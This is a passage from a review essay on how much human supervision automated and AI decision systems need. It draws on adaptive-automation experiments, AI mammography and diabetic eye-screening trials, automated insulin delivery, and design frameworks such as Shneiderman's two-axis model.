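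Adaptive systems are especially prone to such surprises because their behaviour depends on conditions the person may not have noticed. Clearly displaying who is doing what helps, as does advance warning. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), advises designers to signal when and why control is shifting between person and system. But fewer surprises do not always mean better results. In a driving simulator, Itoh and Inagaki (2014) found that a system that took over the steering to avoid a collision was more effective than a warning or a stiffer steering wheel. Drivers found the takeover acceptable but liked it least.

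### Does the timing of help matter?

To show that adaptive automation works, an experiment has to compare it with fixed automation, because a comparison with manual work cannot separate the benefit of well-timed help from the benefit of any help. O'Hara and Higgins found this weakness in several studies, including one by Wilson and Russell (2007) in which performance improved by 50% when signals from the brain, heart and eyes triggered the aid.

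Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser made the proper comparison. Sixteen young adults each completed twelve five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions, supervising a drone and a ground vehicle. They identified targets, steered the vehicle around obstacles and answered radio calls. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on the map moved, which happened eight times per mission. This measured how well they were keeping track of the situation.

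The software checked the person's score after the fourth icon moved, about halfway through the mission. In the adaptive missions, a program that identified targets switched on if the person had noticed fewer than half the moves. In the static missions, it switched on at that point regardless of the score, and in the manual missions it stayed off. Once on, it stayed on until the end. The first two rows below cover the second half of the missions.

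| Measure | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive aid did significantly better than the static aid on icon moves and workload, but not on the questions. This much-cited result is hard to attribute to the aid's timing. The aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the static ones, so people nearly always received identical help. Even if they had noticed every icon move in the other four missions, the adaptive average would have risen by less than 4 percentage points, so something other than timing must explain most of the gap of about 15 points.

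Sebok and colleagues (2003) better isolated the effect of timing in an experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe. Students did a tracking task while sensors recorded their brain activity. One group received help when the recordings showed that their workload was rising. A second group received help on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random times. The first group tracked best and reported the lowest workload. The second group received the same amount of help as the first, so the timing probably made the difference, at least for a simple hand-eye coordination task.

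Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, tested how much automation to use and for how long. People controlled a changing process while monitoring something else. Automation was active for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level. Low-level automation gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels helped people understand the situation better, but did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. Longer periods of automation freed attention for the monitoring task. Combining the best level with the best length of time did not produce the best performance.

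These findings complicate the usual argument for keeping people informed, because the people who understood more did not perform better. They also provide little evidence about triggers, because the machine took over for preset shares of the time, regardless of how the operator was coping. This does not meet O'Hara and Higgins's definition of adaptive automation.

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed studies of adaptive automation and concluded that it generally improves performance but has mixed effects on workload and situation awareness. In one experiment, by De Visser and Parasuraman (2011), people detected no more targets with adaptive aid than with static aid, but reported a lower workload and slightly more trust in the system. There are also few relevant studies. Vogl and colleagues searched for work on adaptive automation in aviation from 2014 to 2023 and chose 133 articles to read in full,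 but only 13 of these had applied it.

### Detecting failures and taking over

Supporters of adaptive automation also hope it will keep people prepared for when the machine fails. An analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), discussed by O'Hara and Higgins, found that more automation improves results while the machine works but worsens them when it fails. Lorenz and colleagues (2001) saw this with a program that helped students manage faults in a simulated life-support system. The program gave no help in 10% of the trials. Students handled those trials more consistently if the program had normally only guided their search for the fault than if it had diagnosed the fault and recommended or carried out a repair.

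Adaptive automation might avoid this trade-off by using a high level of automation when people need it and a lower level at other times. O'Hara and Higgins found only one study, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), that tested whether this helps people detect failures. In it, people without professional training flew a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. Some had to monitor the engines themselves for a period, and others never did. After a period of manual monitoring, people were about 66% better at detecting a failure of the automatic system.

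This result is encouraging, but it supports regular manual practice more than sophisticated triggers. One of the groups took back the task on a fixed timetable, which any hospital could copy without sensors. NuScale, a company that designs small nuclear reactors, planned to have its operators periodically do automated tasks by hand for a similar reason. It is also much easier to learn to recognise a faulty engine reading than a poor choice between two plausible drugs.

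### Deferring the cases a machine gets wrong

In machine learning, the usual trigger is the machine's own expected error. For a case with recorded features *x*, let *e*ₘ(*x*) be the chance that the machine gets it wrong and *e*ₕ(*x*) the chance that the person does. The machine should defer to the person when

*e*ₘ(*x*) > *e*ₕ(*x*).

If some mistakes are worse than others, the comparison uses expected harm instead of the chance of error. If the person's time is valuable, the gap between the machine and the person has to be large enough to justify using it. The estimate of the machine's error usually comes from its own confidence. A confidence of 90% implies a 10% chance of error, which can be checked against past cases. The estimate of the person's error comes from cases in which both her answer and the correct one are on record.

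Suppose a program and a doctor each predict which of 1,000 patients will go into shock. In this invented example, 800 of the patients are of a common type and 200 are unusual.

| Who decides | Errors among 800 common patients | Errors among 200 unusual patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 100 |
| Doctor alone | 80 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 120 |
| Program defers unusual patients | 40 | 40 | 80 |

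The program and the doctor together make fewer errors than either alone, even though the doctor is worse overall, because each is better at different cases. Low confidence in the program's answer does not by itself justify deferring to the doctor. If the doctor were wrong about 35% of the unusual patients, deferring those cases would raise the errors in that group from 60 to 70.

The rule works here because everyone eventually learns whether a patient went into shock. It can fail badly when the question is which drug to give. Suppose a hospital's records contain 2,000 patients who look the same in every recorded respect. Half received epinephrine, and 600 of them died, compared with 400 of the other half. With so many patients, the program can estimate each death rate to within about 3 percentage points, so it confidently recommends withholding the drug.

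Suppose the doctors who treated these patients had also looked at their skin and given epinephrine mostly to those whose skin was mottled, but nobody had recorded how the skin looked.

| | Received epinephrine | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 560 of 800 died (70%) | 160 of 200 died (80%) |
| Normal skin | 40 of 200 died (20%) | 240 of 800 died (30%) |
| All patients | 600 of 1,000 died (60%) | 400 of 1,000 died (40%) |

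If skin was the only unrecorded difference, the drug cut the death rate by 10 percentage points in both groups and looks harmful only because sicker patients received it. The program has no basis for deferring, and more records of the same kind would increase its confidence in the wrong answer. The hospital also has no error rate for the doctor's choices to compare with the program's.

People can write rules to handle some of this ignorance. For example, the hospital could make the program defer every choice for which the Surviving Sepsis Campaign rates the evidence as very low quality. But such a rule is a critical-event trigger, and it covers only the gaps that somebody has already noticed.

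### Recent tests with AI

A system can also vary the kind of help it gives. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. For each decision, the system could give a recommendation with an explanation, only an explanation, advice on request, or no help.

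The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help at random. From the results, a program learned which kind worked best, depending on the AI's uncertainty and on personal traits such as how much someone enjoys hard thinking. They then tested the resulting rules on 316 people and again on 964. Both times, people made more accurate decisions with help chosen for accuracy than with the other kinds of support. According to Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, people and the AI together often did better than either alone.

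Help chosen to teach people was less successful, beating help chosen for accuracy only in the first experiment and only among people who do not much enjoy hard thinking. The same people rarely asked for advice when it was available only on request, which is another reason to doubt that users will always switch on help when they need it. The accuracy result is good evidence that adaptive help can improve decisions, but the program could learn what helped only because the researchers had varied the help at random and could mark every answer right or wrong.

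*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human oversight for AI agents that carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper. The agents worked on the same ten topics at each level. A paper needed a score of at least 5 out of 10 to be accepted, and some runs produced no valid paper.

| Mode | When a person steps in | Valid papers | Accepted papers | Mean score of valid papers |
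|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Gate-Only | Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | Three points before the experiment | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | Three points after the experiment | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| CoPilot | Six important decisions, before and after | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Thorough | The end of every phase | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

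Human help at a few important decisions worked better than no help or constant approval. Liu and colleagues think that approvals at unimportant stages added noise. On one topic, the study was meant to compare eight ways of testing a model, but without human help the software gave all eight the same result of zero. The paper passed an automatic check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements. In CoPilot mode, a person asked the system to check that the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a real comparison.

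Ten topics are too few to rank seven modes with much confidence, especially because results vary from run to run. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the fully automatic mode three times per topic and kept the best paper. The mean score rose to 5.62, higher than Step-by-Step achieved in a single run.

The seven modes also fix the human's role in advance. The software has an adaptive feature, SmartPause, which pauses for the researcher's input when its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overridden it and less often where she has usually approved. SmartPause was not one of the seven modes, so the comparison does not show whether it works. It could also adapt badly to a researcher with automation bias, because each careless approval would make it less likely to pause again.

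### A trial where outcomes can be checked

The largest test of letting a machine decide how much human attention a case receives is a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's assessment, and they decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

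Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A human read every scan, so this is a success for supervised automation that varies the amount of supervision.

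The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the risk-based allocation. The radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's assessment, which may have helped them spot cancers. A third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help, would have separated the two effects.

The trial was possible because researchers could check the outcomes. Further tests show whether a woman who is called back has cancer, and many of the cancers that screening misses cause symptoms before the next appointment, so the researchers could estimate how many cancers each group had missed. They measured whether readers found cancers, but not whether finding them helped the women. Some small tumours would never have caused harm, and no scan shows how long a woman would have lived without treatment.

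### From known answers to unknown ones

Most of the laboratory tasks were much easier to score than medical decisions. Researchers could check whether an icon had moved, and they knew which exercise programme was right for each fictitious patient. O'Hara and Higgins warn that most experiments used students with little training and greatly simplified versions of real systems. Trained operators think differently about their work, so the results need confirming with professionals in real conditions.

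The findings about attention probably apply more widely than those about accuracy. A doctor can lose track of whether she or the system is controlling the pump, or find a sudden handover disruptive, even if no one knows the best drug. Periods of manual work may keep her alert, as they did for people in a flight simulator. These effects depend on how people divide their attention, which the experiments measured fairly directly.

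In the laboratory experiments where adaptive help raised accuracy, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could set a sensible threshold and confirm the improvement. A hospital can do the same for some of the doctor's work. It can measure how quickly she notices a fall in blood pressure and let the pump take over when she is slow. But it cannot score her choice of a third drug, so it has no performance trigger for that choice and cannot tell from its ordinary records whether switching control improved it.

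## The case for full autonomy

If a hospital cannot tell whether its computer chooses the right third drug, it cannot tell whether its doctors do either. Supporters of full autonomy conclude that the hospital should not simply assume that a doctor's approval improves the choice. Reviewing takes time, and a reviewer can replace a good recommendation with a bad one. Reviewers are also likely to become less attentive as the system improves. Where specialists are scarce, requiring a specialist's approval may leave people without care.

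Full autonomy rules out even a human veto, so its supporters have to show that the system does at least as well as the available people and that adding a person would do more harm than good. They often support the first claim with studies in which simple statistical rules predicted outcomes at least as well as experts. A short calculation can clarify the second claim, which concerns the value of human review.

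### What a reviewer corrects and what she spoils

Suppose the computer's recommendation is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a doctor reviews every one. She corrects a share *d* of the wrong recommendations, but she also overrides a share *f* of the correct ones and so spoils them. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review lowers the error rate only if *e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*. The break-even point is

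*e* = *f* / (*d* + *f*).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the doctor corrects 40% of the wrong recommendations and spoils 5% of the correct ones. The break-even point is then an error rate of about 11%.

| Computer's error rate | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 4.75 points | 7.75% |
| 11.1% | 4.4 points | 4.4 points | 11.1% |
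| 25% | 10 points | 3.75 points | 18.75% |

This doctor is eight times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, yet her overrides raise a computer's 5% error rate by 2.75 percentage points because she sees 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. To improve on that computer, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The required ratio rises as the computer gets more accurate, and exceeds 99 when the computer errs in 1% of cases.

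Counting errors is not enough when some do more harm than others. Let *G* be the average harm that each correction prevents, *B* the average harm that each spoiled recommendation causes, and *r* the cost of reviewing one case, including any harm from the delay. Review is worthwhile if

*e·d·G* > (1 − *e*)·*f·B* + *r*.

If each correction to the computer with a 5% error rate prevents 10 units of harm and each spoiled recommendation causes 1, review prevents 20 units of harm and causes 4.75 for every 100 patients. Review is then worthwhile, even though it increases the number of errors, unless its other drawbacks amount to more than about 0.15 units per patient. If waiting for the doctor caused each patient 0.2 units of harm, the hospital would do better without her review.

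A dose limit on the pump would stop, without delay, many of the gross mistakes that a doctor catches easily. Supporters of supervision can point to these mistakes, but with the limit in place, the doctor would mainly have subtler errors left to catch.

### Review as insurance

For the choice of a third drug, the hospital doesn't know the computer's error rate. The change in the error rate that review brings is

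*f* − *e*(*d* + *f*),

which works like an insurance policy. If the computer is perfect, review adds *f*, or 5 points in the example. If the computer is always wrong, review removes *d*, or 40 points.

Suppose the hospital thinks that the computer errs in either 5% or 25% of cases. Review would raise the 5% rate to 7.75% and lower the 25% rate to 18.75%. If the two rates are equally likely, review lowers the average error rate from 15% to 13.25%. If the 25% rate has only a 20% chance of being right, review raises the average from 9% to 9.95%. A cautious hospital might still accept that increase, just as people insure their houses although they expect to pay in more than they get back.

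But the hospital may not know *d* and *f* either. A doctor who has no idea whether epinephrine will help cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, so she will override both equally often. If she overrides 20% of each, her review helps only if the computer is wrong more than half the time. If the computer errs in 5% of cases, her review would raise the error rate to 23%.

Having a reviewer can be a reasonable safeguard when no one knows how good the system is. But in a poorly understood domain, the same lack of knowledge makes it doubtful that a reviewer would do much to protect against the system's errors.

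### Supervision that fades as the system improves

The calculation treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but experiments on error detection have found that operators tend to check less once a machine has been right many times. Suppose the computer's error rate falls from 25% to 12% and the doctor checks less, so that she now corrects only 20% of the wrong recommendations and spoils 2.5% of the correct ones. Her review used to cut the error rate by 6.25 percentage points and now cuts it by 0.2, though the hospital still pays for her time.

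In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information than a person can, and faster, the person cannot check its reasoning as it works. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if a hospital brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which results to accept.

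Supporters of autonomy conclude that partial supervision is unstable. A hospital doctor may review recommendations carefully at first but eventually approve almost all of them. The system is then autonomous in practice, but it never had to pass the tests an autonomous system should face, because everyone believed the doctor was the safeguard.

One response to this problem is a better-than-human condition, under which nobody should rely on a decision tool in high-stakes work unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. This is based on research on pilots, drivers and other operators, which shows that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that training does little to cure it. The most dangerous system is therefore one that is reliable enough to earn trust but still fails from time to time. Complacency hardly matters once a system is close to perfect. Drivers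 don't monitor an automatic gearbox, for example, and they don't need to because there are so few errors to catch.

A tool that falls short of this standard may still be useful. If it is plainly unreliable, people will keep checking it, and it may give them information they lack. Alternatively, designers can split a decision into parts, automate only the parts a machine does almost perfectly, and leave a person with real work to do on the rest. In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year, planned to divide its work this way. Its software would approve simple claims by itself and leave the rest to staff. It could not decline claims, so it might wrongly approve one but could not wrongly refuse an injured person.

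The better-than-human condition is stricter than the calculation above requires. Suppose doctors err in 10% of cases and the unsupervised computer errs in 8%. A hospital that waits for a much better computer accepts 20 extra errors per 1,000 patients in the meantime. Demanding a wide margin makes sense mainly because the 8% is uncertain. The computer may do worse in practice than in tests, conditions may change, and doctors who stop making a decision may be unable to take over when the computer fails. For a choice such as the third drug, the hospital cannot show that the computer errs less often than doctors.

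### When a computer should decide alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how even a careful person can make an accurate computer's results worse. Suppose a doctor has to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much fluid a patient has lost. Many independent and equally informative clues point to the answer. The doctor has some of them and the computer has some, and each averages its own clues to form an estimate. The penalty is the square of the error.

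In the model, the quality of information is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Let *q* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the precision of the doctor's clues and *a* the precision of the computer's. The expected loss is 1/(*q* + *h*) if the doctor decides alone and 1/(*q* + *a*) if the computer does. Let *s* be the share of the computer's clues that the doctor already has.

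An ideal supervisor knows how reliable each source is and how much their information overlaps. When she sees the computer's estimate, she adds only what is new to what she already knew. Full autonomy can never beat her, because she could always repeat the computer's answer. She does better than the computer whenever she has a clue it lacks.

Real people often count the same evidence twice. The doctor may have seen a high lactate level, a sign of poor circulation, and then treat the computer's warning as independent confirmation when the warning rests on the same blood test. Her expected loss is then

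1/*T* + 2*sa*/*T*², where *T* = *q* + *h* + *a*.

The second term is the penalty for overlap, which disappears if she and the computer share no clues. The computer does better alone than with this doctor when its precision exceeds

*a* = [ *h* − 2*sq* + √( (*h* − 2*sq*)² + 8*sh*(*q* + *h*) ) ] / 4*s*.

For example, if *q* and *h* are both 1 and the doctor already has half of the computer's clues, the threshold is about 1.41. The computer should therefore take over when its clues are about 41% more precise than hers. Her expected loss without the computer is 0.500.

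| Precision of the computer's clues | Loss: computer alone | Loss: doctor who double-counts | Loss: ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| 1.8 | 0.357 | 0.388 | 0.355 |

At a precision of 1.8, the doctor who double-counts makes the computer's estimate worse, while the ideal reasoner still improves it slightly. The doctor does worse as overlap increases. If she already had 80% of the clues of a computer with a precision of 0.5, its advice would raise her loss from 0.500 to 0.528, so she would do better not to see it. When overlap is this high, combining the doctor and the computer is never the best choice, and the computer should take over as soon as it is more precise than she is.

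Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if computers keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. In their model, however, the clues available to the computer limit how precise it can become. If enough of the evidence is visible only to the doctor, the computer may never reach the threshold. The hospital could also raise the threshold by training doctors to allow for shared evidence, or by designing the computer to report what they are likely to have missed. The model is therefore an argument only against supervision by people who combine information badly.

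The same paper gives an example in favour of using both. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a computer, using separate evidence, each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A person flagged by one of them, when the other's opinion is unknown, has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the same person, the chance is 83.1%. Two flags together might therefore justify a risky treatment that neither could justify alone.

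Applying the threshold requires figures that hospitals rarely have. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to later research. A hospital also needs to know how precise the doctor and the computer are, and it can find this out only where it eventually learns the right answer.

### Eye screening and the cost of waiting

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, is among the best examples of a machine working without a specialist. The disease causes no symptoms at first. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) reports that early detection and timely treatment can prevent blindness in 95% of people whose disease threatens their sight. But the world has only about 233,000 ophthalmologists, most of them in high-income countries, while about 80% of people with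 diabetes live elsewhere, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

In the trial that led American regulators to authorise the first autonomous diagnostic AI, software called IDx-DR screened 900 patients for diabetic retinopathy in primary-care offices, without a clinician interpreting the images. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the software flagged 87.2% of patients with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it.

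A randomised trial in Tanzania by Cleland and colleagues tested whether such software gets more people to a specialist. In one group, software graded photographs of the retina immediately, and a member of the screening team explained the result and counselled the patient face to face. In the other, a trainee ophthalmologist graded the photographs later, and patients received the result and the same advice by phone, typically after two to four weeks.

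The trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those with disease serious enough for a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). The Tanzanian health ministry has since committed to using AI diagnosis in several regions, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

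This is strong evidence that a slow review can do more harm than the errors it might correct. In an earlier study in Zambia, the same software missed about 8% of the people who needed a referral. Even if a human grader had caught all of them and they had all gone to the clinic, attendance would have risen by only about 8 percentage points, less than half the difference between the groups in Tanzania.

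Some of that difference has other causes. The eight weeks began on the day of screening, so patients in the AI group had more time to act on their results. They also received their counselling in person. The trial was too small to show whether the software saved anyone's sight.

An experiment in Rwanda better isolated the effect of speed. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers used AI to decide who needed a referral, then told some patients at once and others three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Of those told at once, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those told later. Across six studies in several countries, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening, but the results varied widely and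 Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low. A human grader in the clinic could also give an immediate result, as Leigh and colleagues point out, but a clinic can use the software when no grader is available.

The argument from delay supports acting before a person reviews the case, but a person could still review it afterwards. A clinic could give patients their results immediately and have a specialist check the photographs the following week. In Tanzania this would correct only some of the mistakes, because many older and poorer patients have no phone and are hard to call back.

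The software's role in these programmes is also narrow. It determines which patients should see a specialist, and the specialist decides on treatment. If it refers a patient unnecessarily, the patient makes a wasted trip, but the specialist will catch the error. There is no human safeguard for patients the software wrongly clears.

### Automated insulin

Insulin pumps give a machine more control over treatment. In a closed-loop system, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes and a program adjusts the flow of insulin, which lowers glucose, without anyone approving each adjustment. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants. Compared with conventional insulin treatment, closed-loop systems increased the share of time people spent with normal glucose levels by about 22 percentage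 points, or more than five hours a day.

That result shows that automation beats conventional treatment, but not that the person should contribute nothing. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* that most commercial systems are still hybrids that rely on users to announce their meals. The wearer knows when she is about to eat, whereas a program that infers meals from rising glucose typically takes 25 to 40 minutes to detect one. But people forget to announce meals or misjudge how much carbohydrate they contain. The value of the wearer's input, like the value of review, therefore depends on how much she improves the result and how much she worsens it.

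In one simulation reviewed by Ibrahim and colleagues, a fully automated system with accurate meal detection controlled glucose better than a hybrid system. In another, the fully automated system took 40 minutes to detect a meal and did worse than a hybrid whose users announced their meals.

Trials in people are encouraging but small. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports on a trial of 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. With a fully automated system, their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% under conventional treatment, and they spent less time with dangerously low levels. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a trial in which 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes stayed in range about 80% to 83% of the time whether or not they announced meals. However, each method ran for only three days, and the trial was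 too small to detect a modest difference. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports early results from 24 adults which suggest that a newer program may also meet glucose targets without meal announcements.

Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a framework from the charity Breakthrough T1D that gives developers a standard for fully closed-loop systems. Such a system must work without requiring users to announce meals or exercise. Systems in the lowest class must keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than 50% of the time, and those in the highest class more than 90%. In every class, glucose must be below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time. Trials must also show that people with a poor quality of life or high distress about their diabetes improve.

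These systems show that a machine can safely make a long series of treatment decisions without anyone approving them. But even they are not fully autonomous in the strict sense, because the wearer can disconnect the pump.

### Do the successes carry over?

Fast, measurable feedback explains much of the success with insulin. The drug's main effect is well known, the sensor soon shows whether a dose was too small, and the program can correct it with the next one. If a dose was too large, the program can at least stop delivering insulin before glucose falls further.

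Feedback on outcomes explains less of the success with eye screening, because the software does not find out whether the people it clears later go blind. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that removing the clinician widens access but gives up a continual source of feedback. Autonomy was possible because experts could label photographs reliably enough to test the software beforehand. Doctors also already knew that treatment worked, so the software only had to recognise the disease.

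Making small adjustments to a patient's norepinephrine dose resembles the insulin problem, and recognising which patients are about to go into shock resembles eye screening. Choosing a third drug is different from both, because a quick rise in blood pressure does not show that the patient is more likely to survive. Deciding to detain a defendant before trial is also different, because the court never sees what the defendant would have done if released.

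Supporters of autonomy can reply that if nobody can show whether the doctor or the computer chooses better, the hospital might as well use whichever is faster and cheaper. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it leaves out how many patients a mistake could harm. If methylene blue turns out to be harmful, only some intensive-care patients will have received it, because specialists disagree about the drug, whereas a single program running in every hospital could have given it to all of them.

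The argument from delay is also much weaker in poorly understood domains. Waiting for a specialist harms people with diabetic eye disease because treatment works and the disease gets worse without it. But nobody knows whether methylene blue saves the lives of patients in septic shock, so it is unclear whether waiting for a doctor to approve it would cause deaths.

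## The view that the choice is wrongly framed

A third group of writers rejects the assumption, common among supporters of both supervision and autonomy, that the doctor loses whatever control the computer gains. Some argue that a system can do most of the work while a person stays firmly in control. Others argue that when a computer takes over part of a job, it always changes the rest of the job too.

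### Control and automation as separate scales

The ten-level scale runs from human control to machine autonomy along a single line, so every step towards automation reduces human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) replaces the line with two axes, one for how much the computer does and one for how much control the person has.

| | Low automation | High automation |
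|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano, bicycle | Camera |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap | Pacemaker, airbag |

A modern camera and a pacemaker are both highly automated. The camera sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, so it belongs at the top right, where human control is also high. A pacemaker belongs at the bottom right, where human control is low, because the wearer has no time to approve each heartbeat.

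Shneiderman accepts low human control for tasks that need very rapid action, and for tasks that are predictable and fairly well understood. He thinks complex, poorly understood tasks need both high automation and high human control, because they require creative decisions and their circumstances vary. If designers can standardise the circumstances, as they did with elevator shafts, the computer can take more control.

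He also sorts systems by what is at stake. He places "consequential applications" between software that recommends films and life-critical devices such as pacemakers. These applications include medical, legal and financial systems that can do substantial good or harm, and a decision-maker may have time to think about a recommendation, question it or consult a colleague. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which was designed to predict flu outbreaks and worked at first, but failed because its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms and users' behaviour. The choice of a third drug for septic shock falls between his consequential and life-critical classes, since the harm can be irreversible but the doctor usually has a few minutes.

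The diagram shows a difference that the ten levels don't capture. Suppose one computer displays a dose and an "approve" button, and another lets the doctor change the target blood pressure, compare several doses, set an upper limit and stop the pump at any time. Both wait for her approval, so both are at level 5, but the second gives her much more control.

However, Shneiderman warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation. He approves, for example, of systems that stop train drivers from speeding round curves. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the software, and pilots were not trained to override it.

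Shneiderman supports his claim about poorly understood tasks with examples but does not test it. Better controls would let the doctor act on what she knows, but she would not learn from them whether epinephrine helps.

### How automation changes the work

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) also replaces the single line with two dimensions, but both describe the machine. Self-sufficiency is how well it can manage without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. People trust a machine too much if they give it more freedom than it can handle, and rely on it too little if they restrict a capable one. NASA, for example, kept its early Mars rovers under close control because a failure would have been so costly. Nobody knows how self-sufficient the computer is at choosing a third drug, so a hospital that restricts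 it cannot tell whether the restriction is prudent or wasteful.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object more broadly to the idea that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else as it was. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed dividing work by comparing what people and machines do well, and engineers have used this method since. Dekker and Woods argue that it fails because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They think designers should ask how to make people and machines work well together.

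*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a study by Cook and Woods (1996) of a new operating-room system for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to plug in cables, label each channel, zero the sensors and choose which readings to show in a fixed window. They came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again before every operation. Gathering information is usually the easiest stage to automate, yet automating it here created new work for the staff that nobody had planned.

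This objection also applies to adaptive automation. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that people and machines share many tasks, so there may be no separate piece of work to hand over. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, say that adaptive automation still relies on the idea of levels to decide who does what. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, or what the person and the machine need from each other.

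On the ward, a designer might begin with the small corrections to norepinephrine. When the doctor makes them herself, she notices that she keeps having to raise the dose, a sign that the patient is getting worse. If the pump makes them, the blood pressure stays on target and she may miss the deterioration. The pump should therefore show her how fast the dose has risen. It should also let her indicate that she is about to turn the patient, so it does not react to a brief change in pressure. A designer who only chose a level of automation for the pump could easily overlook both needs.

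Coactive design is a good way to find such problems, because designers can watch people use a prototype. It helps less in deciding who should choose the third drug. To work out what the doctor and the computer can contribute to that choice, the designer needs to know how well each makes it.

### The 2018 dispute over levels

In a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, David Kaber, who had helped develop levels of automation, examined their weaknesses, and other researchers replied. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and do not address the right design question.

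Kaber wants to improve the levels of automation rather than abandon them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he argues that designers need detailed accounts of how people respond to each level, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

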